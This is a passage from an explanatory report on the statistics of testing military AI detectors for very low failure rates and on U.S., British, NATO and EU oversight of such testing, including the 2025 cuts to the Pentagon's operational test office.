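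Systems that meet the limit often fail such tests. A system with a failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 cases without a failure. Allowing a few failures improves its chance of passing but takes more cases, and *CORE-RL* (2026) notes that the number grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the limit. Testers can also make a weaker claim. The same paper calculates that about 45 trials without a failure are enough for 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%.

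### Frames from the same flight

The rule assumes independent trials, but a drone's camera records many nearly identical frames of the same launcher. If a detector finds the launcher in one frame, it will probably find it in the next, so the second frame adds little evidence.

Statisticians correct for this with the design effect,

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the number of frames per flight and *ρ* is the correlation between the detector's results on two frames from the same flight. Suppose testers have 3,000 frames from 30 flights, or 100 per flight, and *ρ* is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.2 = 20.8, so the frames are worth about 3,000 / 20.8 = 144 independent trials. With no failures, they support a limit of about 2% on the failure rate. A tester who counted every frame as independent would claim 0.1%.

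More frames from the same flights would hardly help. With 1,000 frames per flight, the data would be worth 149 independent trials, and adding more frames could never raise that above 150. Ten frames per flight would be worth 107 trials and need a tenth of the labelling that 100 frames do. To support the 0.1% claim at 100 frames per flight, the testers would need about 620 flights.

These figures are approximate, because the exact limit depends on how failures cluster. Testers can't estimate *ρ* from a test with no failures, so they have to take it from earlier tests or guess. In the worst case, the detector gets either every frame right or every frame wrong on each flight. The 3,000 frames then count as only 30 trials, and the limit is about 10%.

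Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, used real data to study car detectors that use lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A detector can keep its share of wrong detections below a limit by rejecting detections whose uncertainty is above a cut-off. Patel and Jung set the cut-off under one condition, such as clear weather, and tested whether the detector still met the limit under another, such as rain.

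The study included 240 such comparisons. Counting each frame as an independent trial gave a definite answer in 168 of them. Counting each continuous recording as one trial gave a definite answer in only five, all at the loosest limit of 10%. The 968 frames of rain data came from just 24 recordings of about 20 seconds each. By the zero-failure rule, 24 trials without a failure can't support a limit below about 12%.

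In the frame-by-frame results, the transferred cut-offs that met a 1% limit also rejected at least 71% of the correct detections. A system can have a low failure rate because it seldom answers, so a reliability claim should also state how often the system answers.

### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

Ordinary error rates take fairly little testing to measure. About 400 independent images of launchers are enough to measure a recall of 80% to within four percentage points. Showing that a failure almost never happens takes far more. The coalition flew roughly 41,000 sorties in the 2003 Iraq war. To show that an air defence system like Patriot would misclassify fewer than one friendly sortie in that many, testers would need about 123,000 sorties without an error.

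Civil aviation sets far stricter targets. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. On average, testers would wait more than a million years to see a failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000.

Engineers had hoped to avoid such long tests by fixing bugs and extrapolating from the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

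Another idea was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that most of them agree on. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But when researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli argued that nobody could confirm independence without testing the combined system for as long as a single program would need.

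*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows that if an assessor starts with no useful knowledge of a program and it runs for *t* hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is only 50%. After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 and a 10% chance of running for another 9,000.

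Testing of a command and control system showed diminishing returns. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the estimated time between failures grew less than fourfold. Programmers tend to find the faults that cause failures most often first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less.

Neither paper shows that reliability figures are worthless. In a retrospective newsletter article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) objected to readers who credited them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. They wrote that the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability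 in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in every case.

Designers can also avoid relying on one very reliable program. At the time of the 1993 paper, British nuclear guidance let engineers assume no better than one failure in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software, so a plant that needed greater reliability had to have separate safety mechanisms.

### Evidence from outside the test

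Bayesian statistics lets an assessor start with a belief based on other evidence, called a prior, and update it with test results. Few assessors can justify a complete prior, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate. Conservative Bayesian inference, as described in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), requires only a partial statement, such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000", and uses the most pessimistic prior consistent with it.

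*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives the example of an assessor who is 75% sure that a system fails on at most one demand in 100,000 and wants to claim at most one in 10,000. If the tests are independent, the assessor needs about 20,500 tests without a failure to be 95% confident in the claim, compared with 30,000 under the zero-failure rule. An assessor who started 90% sure would need about 8,300, and one who started 95% sure would need none.

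The reduction in testing is only as justified as the initial belief. A supplier's record is weak support for that belief because it usually covers few comparable products. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the next project an 11/12, or about 92%, chance of success if all ten earlier projects succeeded and the assessor knows nothing else.

Salako and Zhao also found that a long clean record can eventually reduce an assessor's confidence. Suppose an assessor is 75% sure that a system fails once in 100,000 cases, and otherwise expects it to fail once in 1,000. The assessor also sees a 5% chance that the test is broken and passes everything. After 10,000 clean cases, confidence in the lower failure rate rises to 98%. After a million, it falls back to 75%, because even a system with the lower rate should have failed about ten times by then, so the clean record is now mostly evidence that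 the test is broken.

Simulation makes it practical to run very large numbers of tests, especially for systems that seldom have to act. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could check the one-in-a-billion target in about 16 days. Simulated cases also come labelled with the correct answers. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes that obtaining enough labelled cases is usually very time-consuming.

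Testing in simulation assumes that the simulator includes whatever makes the real system fail. If it leaves out a kind of glare that blinds the camera once in 10,000 flights, a billion simulated flights won't reveal the problem. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini wrote that faster computers had made extensive testing feasible, and that doubts about the test software and its automatic checker then became more important.

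Formal methods prove mathematically that a program meets a specification. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) combines such proofs with sampling. Testing alone would take about three billion runs without a failure to support a failure rate of one in a billion. If a proof covers all but a millionth of the inputs a program will receive, testers can support the same rate by showing that the program fails on fewer than one in 1,000 of the remaining inputs, which takes 2,995 failure-free runs on those inputs.

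The proof needs a correct specification, and the testers need to know how often each kind of input occurs. Nobody has a precise definition of a missile launcher in terms of pixels, so this approach suits the ordinary software around a detector better than the detector itself. For example, engineers might prove that a weapon can't fire without an approval signal, but not that the officer who approved the target had correct information.

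The Pentagon's operational test office has sponsored work on combining different kinds of test. *Test and Evaluation Methods for Middle-Tier Acquisition (MTA)* (Freeman, Kerr and colleagues, 2023) describes Bayesian methods for pooling results from contractors' tests, government development tests, live fire, simulation and operational tests. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar approach for AI, using cheap, less realistic tests to help plan the expensive ones.

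Testers have to decide how much weight to give a less realistic test. Suppose a detector passes 10,000 simulated cases and 200 real ones. If each simulated case counts as a tenth of a real one, the evidence equals 1,200 real cases and supports an upper limit of 0.25% on the failure rate. If each counts as a hundredth, the evidence equals 300 real cases and the limit rises to 1%. The real cases could help testers choose the weight, but 200 are too few to show whether rare failures are as common in the simulator as in the field.

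Pooled records also need to include the type of each failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines records that show that a classifier failed but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a danger. The paper finds that such data can lead to dangerously optimistic claims even when assessors try to use it cautiously.

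### Small secret test sets

A compartment may have only a few hundred confirmed images of a foreign launcher, so its testers are likely to reuse them. Suppose developers submit 20 versions of a detector, each with a true miss rate of 1%, and test them all on the same 299 images. Each version has about a 5% chance of a perfect score. If the versions make their mistakes on different images, the chance that at least one scores perfectly is 64%. The developers could then field that version with an apparently sound claim that it misses fewer than 1% of launchers.

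Testers can correct for the number of attempts if they know it. Patel and Jung divide the allowed chance of error by the number of results that a safety argument relies on. With 20 attempts, each would be allowed a 0.25% chance of error instead of 5%, which raises the number of images required from 299 to 597. But this correction isn't enough if developers learn which images their detector missed and adjust the next version to catch them, because the new version might not be any better at finding launchers in other images.

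The usual remedy is to keep separate data for choosing a model and for the final test, as Patel and Jung did. If there are 300 images of a rare launcher, splitting them in half leaves 150 for the final test, which can support an upper limit on the error rate no lower than about 2%. Testers can also tell developers only whether the detector passed, which protects the test set but makes the detector harder to fix.

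One advantage of secrecy is that developers can't train on test images they have never seen. Even so, testers may not be able to confirm that the training and test data are separate. Seif and colleagues point out that the Pentagon may lack access to a company's proprietary training data, and security rules may stop it from sharing its own data. A commercial satellite company could also have sold the developer an image that is in the secret test set.

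### Stand-ins for secret data

Developers who can't access the classified data test on unclassified or synthetic substitutes. Smith and colleagues recommend using substitutes only when testing with the actual data and deployment environment isn't possible. Someone with access to both has to check how closely the substitutes match the real data.

Passing every test on stand-in data supports a reliability claim only for the conditions the data represents. Suppose the stand-in data covers 95% of what a detector will meet, and the detector passes all 2,995 independent test cases. Its failure rate under those conditions is probably below 0.1%. But it could still fail every time in the other 5%, perhaps because the data has no images of a secret type of camouflage. Its overall failure rate could therefore be as high as 5.1%.

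A small test on the missing conditions would greatly lower the limit on the overall failure rate. If cleared testers ran 59 independent cases with the camouflage and saw no failures, they could put an upper limit of 5% on the failure rate with camouflage. The overall limit would then drop from 5.1% to about 0.35%, with at least 90% confidence that both parts of the calculation hold. This assumes the testers know which conditions the stand-in lacks and how common they are.

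### A new version needs new evidence

Retraining can change a model's answers on cases unrelated to the reason for the update. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that tests support a reliability claim only if testers ran them on the same version of the software that the claim covers. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about bug fixes in 1993. A bad fix can do unlimited harm, and the only way they saw to gain confidence in a fix was to run the program for a long time afterwards.

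Testers would need about 100 independent, failure-free trials a day to support a 0.1% limit on the failure rate within the Pentagon's 30-day target for fielding new models. If each flight provides 100 frames, with a correlation of 0.2 between frames from the same flight, they would need about 21 flights a day. Only cleared staff can do this work on a classified network, and the supplier may not tell them what it changed in the model.

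Testers can reuse some of the evidence about an old version of a system by comparing the old version with the new one. *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues, 2023) describes differential testing, in which testers give similar programs the same inputs and investigate any difference in the answers. The new version can be wrong only where the old one was wrong or where the two disagree. If the old failure rate is below 0.1% and the versions disagree on fewer than 0.1% of cases, the new failure rate is below 0.2%.

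Comparing the two versions' answers doesn't require ground truth, so testers can use recent, unlabelled secret images. But the old limit must still hold for those images, and the method can't detect mistakes that both versions make. It also suits detectors better than language models, whose correct answers vary in wording.

### Inputs an adversary chooses

All these calculations assume that testers choose cases in the proportions the system will meet in use, which Salako and Zhao call the operational profile. An enemy who finds a weakness can change those proportions. If a certain netting always hides a launcher from a detector but only one launcher in a million has it, the detector could easily pass thousands of realistic tests, then miss every launcher once the enemy discovers the weakness and puts the netting on all of them.

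An enemy can do serious damage by controlling only a few inputs. If a detector fails on 0.1% of ordinary cases, and an adversary alters 1% of all cases and succeeds with 90% of those, the overall failure rate is

0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 90% ≈ 1.0%,

ten times the rate in the ordinary test.

Chandrasekaran et al. and Smith et al. therefore treat resistance to attack separately from ordinary performance. Testers can still apply the zero-failure rule to attacks. If 299 independent attempts with one method all fail, that method probably works less than 1% of the time. But the result doesn't cover a better method, or an attacker who learns from each attempt. Kaur argues more generally that a measured failure rate depends on both the model and the test procedure, so choosing inputs differently can change the rate even if the model stays the same.

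## Official testing before and after fielding

Before the American armed forces buy a weapon in quantity, its manufacturer and then government engineers test it for design flaws. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) calls these two stages developmental testing. In the final stage, operational testing, a unit of ordinary troops uses the weapon under realistic combat conditions. AI systems go through the same process with a few extra rules, but many take faster routes with fewer legal requirements.

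### From the contractor to the troops

A drone might use an image detector to find missile launchers and attack one when an operator approves. The contractor would measure the detector's precision and recall on images held back from training. Because the contractor chooses those images and gets paid if the drone succeeds, government engineers would then fly it over a test range where they know the position of every vehicle. They might measure recall at several heights and in bad weather, compare the detector's confidence scores with how often it is correct, and cut the radio link to see what the drone does.

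In the operational test, soldiers fly the drone, usually overseen by their own service's test agency, such as the Army Test and Evaluation Command. The testers must judge whether the drone is effective (a unit can do its job with it) and suitable (the unit can keep it working and use it safely). A detector with 90% recall may still fail if launchers drive off after 10 minutes and crews need 20 to check an alarm, because the unit will hit very few of the launchers.

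American law doesn't count a computer simulation on its own as an operational test. It also bars the contractor's employees from helping with the test of a major programme, except in ways they would help in a war. This restriction matters for AI suppliers because their engineers could greatly improve a detector's score by retraining it between test flights.

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) must approve the operational test plan for each major programme. The director reports to both the defence secretary and Congress, which created the post in 1983. According to a letter published by the U.S. Senate (2026), Congress acted after scandals over the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, which failed its tests.

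### Who decides, and what they may skip

| Stage | Who runs it | What they measure | Who decides | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's tests | The company | Performance against the contract | The programme office | The office can accept a weaker result |
| Government developmental tests | Programme staff and service test centres | Design, safety, fit with other equipment | The programme's managers, under policy set by the research under secretary | Managers can tailor the plan |
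| Operational test | The service's test agency | Effectiveness and suitability | DOT&E approves the plan and judges the test, for major programmes | The legal requirement covers major programmes only |
| Live-fire test | Government testers | Whether the system survives attack and destroys its targets | DOT&E reviews it | The defence secretary can waive the full test by certifying to Congress that it would be unreasonably expensive and impractical |
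| Full production | The programme office prepares the case | All of the above, plus cost and need | A senior acquisition official | Troops may use the system before the operational test is over |

DOT&E can't veto a weapon. A major programme may not go beyond a small first production run until the operational test is complete and Congress has the director's report, but the acquisition official can order full production even if the report is damning. The Pentagon can also send an unfinished system to war, and the director must then report on whatever evidence exists. The director's influence comes mostly from the embarrassment a bad report can cause.

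Two faster acquisition routes matter for AI. The "middle tier of acquisition" is for prototypes and equipment that a service can field within five years. The software pathway is for programmes that release new versions at least once a year. Neither route automatically requires operational testing, as the major-programme route does, even when the programme is very large. DOT&E can still add such a programme to its oversight list, and the services have their own testing rules, so a system on a fast route may be thoroughly tested. However, this depends much more on the people running the programme than it would on the major-programme route.

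### Testing duties in Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) sets additional rules for the design, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

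Both kinds must pass realistic developmental and operational tests. The results must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. The weapon must complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator. Testers must also look for behaviour that nobody designed. The directive sets no failure rate or sample size, so two programmes could both comply while providing very different amounts of evidence.

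Most autonomous weapons also need a senior review before development and another before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both. The under secretary for research joins the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins the second. Some systems are exempt, such as supervised defences that shoot down missiles aimed at a ship or base. The deputy defence secretary can waive these reviews for urgent military need, but not the weapon's legal review.

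The launcher-hunting drone doesn't need a senior review, because an operator approves each attack. It would need one if an update let it attack without approval. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) notes that policy can put the same machine in either class. The maker of the Altius drone has said it can carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator made the final decision to attack.

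The phrase "specific groups of targets" is also hard to turn into a test. In an example from Just Security, a commander sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks, and the formation scatters before the drones arrive. It's unclear whether the drones are then allowed to hunt for the individual tanks. Testers who used only a stationary formation would not see what the swarm does when the formation scatters.

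Any change to the weapon after the first operational test requires more testing to check that critical safety features still work. The directive calls for regression tests, which rerun old cases on the new version, with automated tools where possible. These tests must identify any new operating states (such as "searching" or "awaiting approval") and new ways of moving between them. This works well for conventional software, but a retrained detector can have the same states as the old one and still start misidentifying fuel trucks as launchers, so testers must also measure its precision and recall again.

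Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision added a working group to help with the review process and a flow chart to show which weapons need review, but no major new limits.

Another gap in the directive is its focus on weapons. Just Security notes that AI now does or advises on work that comes before anyone aims a weapon, and that it is unclear where software that plans and carries out several steps would fall in the Pentagon's categories. A missile that hits the coordinates it receives has worked correctly, even if they are the coordinates of a school. Catching the kind of mistake made at Minab requires testing the database, the targeting software and the approval process together.

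### The 2023 diagnosis and the guidance that followed

The National Academies' 2023 study for the Air Force found that the service had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI-enabled systems. Its recommendations included naming a senior officer or official to champion the work, training testers in AI, and testing throughout a system's life instead of mainly at the end of development.

In December 2024, DOT&E issued DoD Manual 5000.101, on operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. In February 2025, the research under secretary's office issued a guidebook on developmental testing. Both treat testing as continuing after fielding, but they don't have equal force. According to GAO, Pentagon test policies are mandatory, while guidance is generally optional.

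On paper, these documents address much of what the National Academies found missing, but they apply to the whole department and don't prove that the Air Force changed its practice. The recommendations about people have fared worse, at least in the Pentagon's central offices. Within months of the guidebook's release, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office that wrote the manual by about three quarters.

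### The cuts to the operational test office

In his May 2025 order, Hegseth blamed DOT&E's "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" for slowing weapons delivery, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. Members of Congress have since asked for the analysis behind that figure.

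Accounts of the cut differ because they start from different totals. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that authorised civilian positions fell 76%, from 126 to 30. Military Times counted the 82 civilians and 12 military officers actually working there and described the cut as more than half. The number of positions later rose to 45.

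GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows where the civilian positions went:

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

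The first column adds up to 89, not 126. The missing positions may have belonged to units the reorganisation abolished. One of the two directorates it eliminated handled strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, according to Defense News. Its work on emerging technologies probably included AI.

DOT&E's oversight list shrank too, from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after holding between 237 and 266 in each of the previous four years. Some programmes left for ordinary reasons, such as cancellation or the end of testing, and the office removed others because it decided they no longer needed oversight. Even with the shorter list, there were 3.8 programmes per civilian position at the start of 2026, up from 2.1 before the cuts. Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, some in unfamiliar fields, and described gaps in electronic warfare expertise.

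Only 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts were on the list in February 2026, although Congress had given DOT&E $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to monitor more of them. The services test their own equipment, so the other 95 or so may still have been tested, but no independent Pentagon office was checking those tests. DOT&E's staff warned that the services could use the middle tier to avoid operational and live-fire tests altogether.

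The cuts also left DOT&E's staff with fewer secure rooms in which to work on classified material, which made secret programmes harder to oversee, according to GAO. Staff lost access to test data for about two months because the order ended the contract with the research institute that stored it. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether to explicitly require oversight of classified programmes, and whether DOT&E needs its own data store and additional secure space.

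GAO concluded that the cuts increase the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortcomings. It did not identify a weapon where this had happened, but that is weak reassurance because the office that would document such a shortcoming lost its staff.

Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that DOT&E had also removed all its public reports from its website. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross objected in the August letter to Hegseth, noting that the annual reports were already unclassified. The passage of law they quote requires the director to give Congress an unclassified version of any classified report but doesn't mention a website, so Congress may still be receiving reports that outside researchers can't read.

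Congress has pushed back, with limited effect. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 directs the secretary to request enough money for DOT&E to do its duties. A separate spending law gave the office 60 days to report on how the reorganisation had affected testing. Defense News found that the office hadn't submitted that report by May 2026.

### New models within 30 days

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 set a goal of fielding the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. It created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by statute. It also stated that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning models that don't quite do what their users intend. According to GAO, the strategy redefined "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's name for its work on safe and trustworthy AI, to include using models free from suppliers'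 restrictions on lawful military uses.

The board can't waive the operational test of a major programme, because the law requires it. Directive 3000.09 and the AI testing manual are department policy, so the board appears able to waive their requirements, though the directive has its own waiver procedure. If the board doesn't publish a list of its waivers, outsiders can't tell which tests it waived for a particular model.

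The officials in charge of adopting AI and those in charge of testing it have also moved closer together in the Pentagon's chain of command. Since August 2025, the chief AI officer has reported to the under secretary for research, who also oversees developmental testing. Within the AI office, the Responsible AI Division is expected both to build trust through rigorous testing and monitoring and to remove policy barriers. Putting one official over both adoption and testing might get testers involved earlier, as GAO recommends, but that official also has to answer for missing the 30-day goal.

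On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which directs the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It reversed several Biden-era oversight requirements, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). It also ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, a deadline that NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gave as early September. The update could change any of the 2023 testing duties.

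A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth in a letter how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a revision sped up fielding and shortened testing. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes an attempt in Congress to write its own rules. If Congress made the testing duties law, a board that waives non-statutory requirements could no longer remove them.

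The White House has asked AI companies to accept outside checks. On 29 September companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (The administration now calls all AI "super intelligence".) On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of that month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors could be in place a month before the standards are.

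Only four of those six companies are among the eight in the Pentagon's May agreements for classified networks. The other four companies in the agreements, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Reflection, are not on Reuters' list. An auditor who examines a company's controls also learns little about how its model handles secret reports, unless the government lets the auditor see those reports.

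### Ten AI systems under review

GAO's October 2026 report on Responsible AI gives a rare look at individual projects. The auditors asked ten parts of the Pentagon, including the military services and NGA, about one AI system each. The systems included equipment for recognizing targets and for seeing through camouflage (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

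| Question about the selected system | Answers, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Did any of its requirements match the Responsible AI principles? | Four said none did |
| Would anyone monitor its outputs continuously after fielding? | Seven said yes, three didn't know |
| Had the office identified operational risks? | Six said yes, four said no |
| Did guidance set up an oversight body, or begin to? | Nine said yes |

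EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* reports these figures. The first answer matters most for testing because testers normally measure a system against its requirements. If nobody required a detector's confidence scores to be accurate, the detector can pass every test even when those scores are terribly calibrated. An oversight body can do little about this without a relevant requirement to enforce.

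Ten cases are too few to show how common these gaps are among the 378 AI uses the Pentagon had counted by February, a total officials thought was probably too low. Offices also described their own projects, which may have made the answers more flattering. The survey ran from June to August 2025, before the January strategy, so it can't show whether the push for speed made matters worse.

*Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of the report by the news site Bot Mutiny, describes two replies that bear directly on classified systems. The Marine Corps said that Responsible AI tools weren't available in the classified environment, and the Air Force said that companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data and algorithms. If the Marines' experience is typical, the Pentagon's tools for checking AI are available only on unclassified networks, where failures are easier to notice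 than on classified ones.

Few people are available to fix this. The Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised positions by February 2026, and officials thought it was unlikely to fill the rest while the AI office was restructuring. The council that coordinates the work across the department didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025, which officials blamed on other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. Of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for Responsible AI, 29 were still unfinished in April.

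The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staffing. It had also accepted an earlier recommendation from GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), which found that the Pentagon and three other agencies weren't systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases, such as which contract terms on testing or data rights had worked. Without those lessons, one programme office could discover too late that its contract gives testers no access to the training data, and another could then sign a contract with the same gap. Outsiders can't easily look for such repeated mistakes, because the Pentagon, unlike most federal agencies, doesn't have to publish an inventory of its AI uses.

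### The case for speed

GAO calculated in 2025 that 79 major American weapons programmes were expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver their first capability, up from ten years in 2019. While troops wait, they fight with older equipment that may be worse. Hegseth made this argument in a November 2025 speech quoted by Defense News: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

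The argument for fielding a new system at once is strong when the old one is bad. Suppose a force has to find 200 launchers a year. Its present detector misses 40% of them, or 80 a year. A new one misses 20%, or 40 a year, unless it has a hidden fault that makes it miss 90% in the field, or 180 a year. The chance of such a fault is 10%. If the force fields the new detector at once and never finds the fault, it will miss 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 180 = 54 launchers in the first year on average. If it keeps using the old detector while it tests the new one for a year, it will miss 80.

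A short test does better than either. If one month of testing would reveal the fault, and the force kept the old detector whenever testing found one, the force would miss about 47 launchers over the year. With these numbers, testing is worth the delay if it takes less than about three months and ten days.

The answer changes if the fault is more dangerous than a missed launcher. A detector that sometimes mistakes a bus for a launcher can cause deaths that the old system would not have caused, and commanders can't offset those deaths against launchers found. The calculation also requires a rough estimate of how likely a hidden fault is, which is hard to get for a new kind of AI without testing it.

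Former senior defence officials who criticised the 2025 cuts to DOT&E told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the cuts could get weapons to troops sooner but risked losing the office's independent oversight (*Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*). They argue that a programme's managers have staked money and careers on its success, so someone else needs to judge the results.

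GAO disputes that testing causes most of the delay. It calls testing the "canary in the coal mine" because tests often reveal that a programme's managers promised too much at the start. Skipping the test would deliver the drone sooner, but the drone would still fail to find launchers. GAO proposes involving testers from the start of a programme, testing small versions repeatedly and asking users for feedback throughout, as leading companies do. It found that Pentagon policies for major and middle-tier programmes largely lacked these practices, while those for software and urgent purchases included more of them.

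This is the best answer to the dispute for AI in particular. Waiting a year for a single large test is too slow for a detector that is updated every month, but testers can run it automatically on a set of old cases overnight and fly it with a real crew a few times each week. This routine needs permanent testers, stored data and secure rooms, and DOT&E lost some of each in 2025. The Pentagon agreed fully with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations and partly with five. The U.S. Senate letter states that the Pentagon had carried out none of them by August 2026.

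### Britain, NATO and the European Union

Britain's main rulebook for military AI is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It covers AI across the ministry's work, including software that isn't part of a weapon, so a British equivalent of Maven would fall under it. Each major part of the ministry must appoint a senior officer responsible for AI. Project teams must assess ethical and safety risks from the start, refer riskier projects to more senior people, and keep checking a system after it enters service.

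JSP 936 also builds on the British practice of asking for a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. The team behind the launcher-hunting drone would have to explain why its test results apply to the places where the army plans to fly it, so distribution shift would be harder to overlook than if the drone only had to reach a pass mark.

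A safety case can also be completed without properly examining whether the system is safe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the aircraft's safety case was riddled with errors and that the people preparing it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. Britain then created an independent military aviation regulator. JSP 936 is ministry policy, not an act of Parliament, and it does not give any British official a legal duty to report test results to Parliament like DOT&E's duty to report to Congress.

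NATO has principles for AI but leaves most testing to its members. Its 2021 strategy lists six principles, including reliability and "governability", the ability to detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off. The allies later set up a review board to turn the principles into practical standards, and a revised strategy in 2024 called for a network of test centres across the alliance. NATO also buys some systems for itself. In March 2025 it acquired a version of the Maven Smart System for its operational headquarters, six months after setting out what it needed. NATO highlighted the speed of the purchase in its announcement but published no error rates for the system.

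This is a problem for allies who share targets. If an American detector flags a launcher and a British crew is asked to attack it, the crew's commanders may know only that the United States considers the detector reliable. They may not be able to see the test results, and the two countries may have tested for different conditions.

The European Union's AI Act requires testing and documentation for many high-risk civilian systems, but Article 2(3) exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption applies to private contractors as well as governments. The act's preamble justifies the exemption partly on the ground that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states.

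The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. If a company sells the same image detector to an army and to a civilian border agency, the civilian version has to meet whatever duties the act sets for that use, while the army's version doesn't. The army could ask to see the civilian test records, which would give it some evidence about the software without running its own tests. Those records would cover civilian images, though, so the army would still have to test how well the detector recognises a launcher under a net.

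## Red-teaming and outside evaluation

Red-teaming is a deliberate search for failures by people acting as an adversary or a careless user. An operational test can show how often a detector finds launchers under the camouflage nets used on a test range, but it may not show what happens when an enemy tries one net after another until something works. Outsiders have trouble red-teaming secret systems because the government usually won't show them its data and the supplier often won't show them its model.

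### How a red team works

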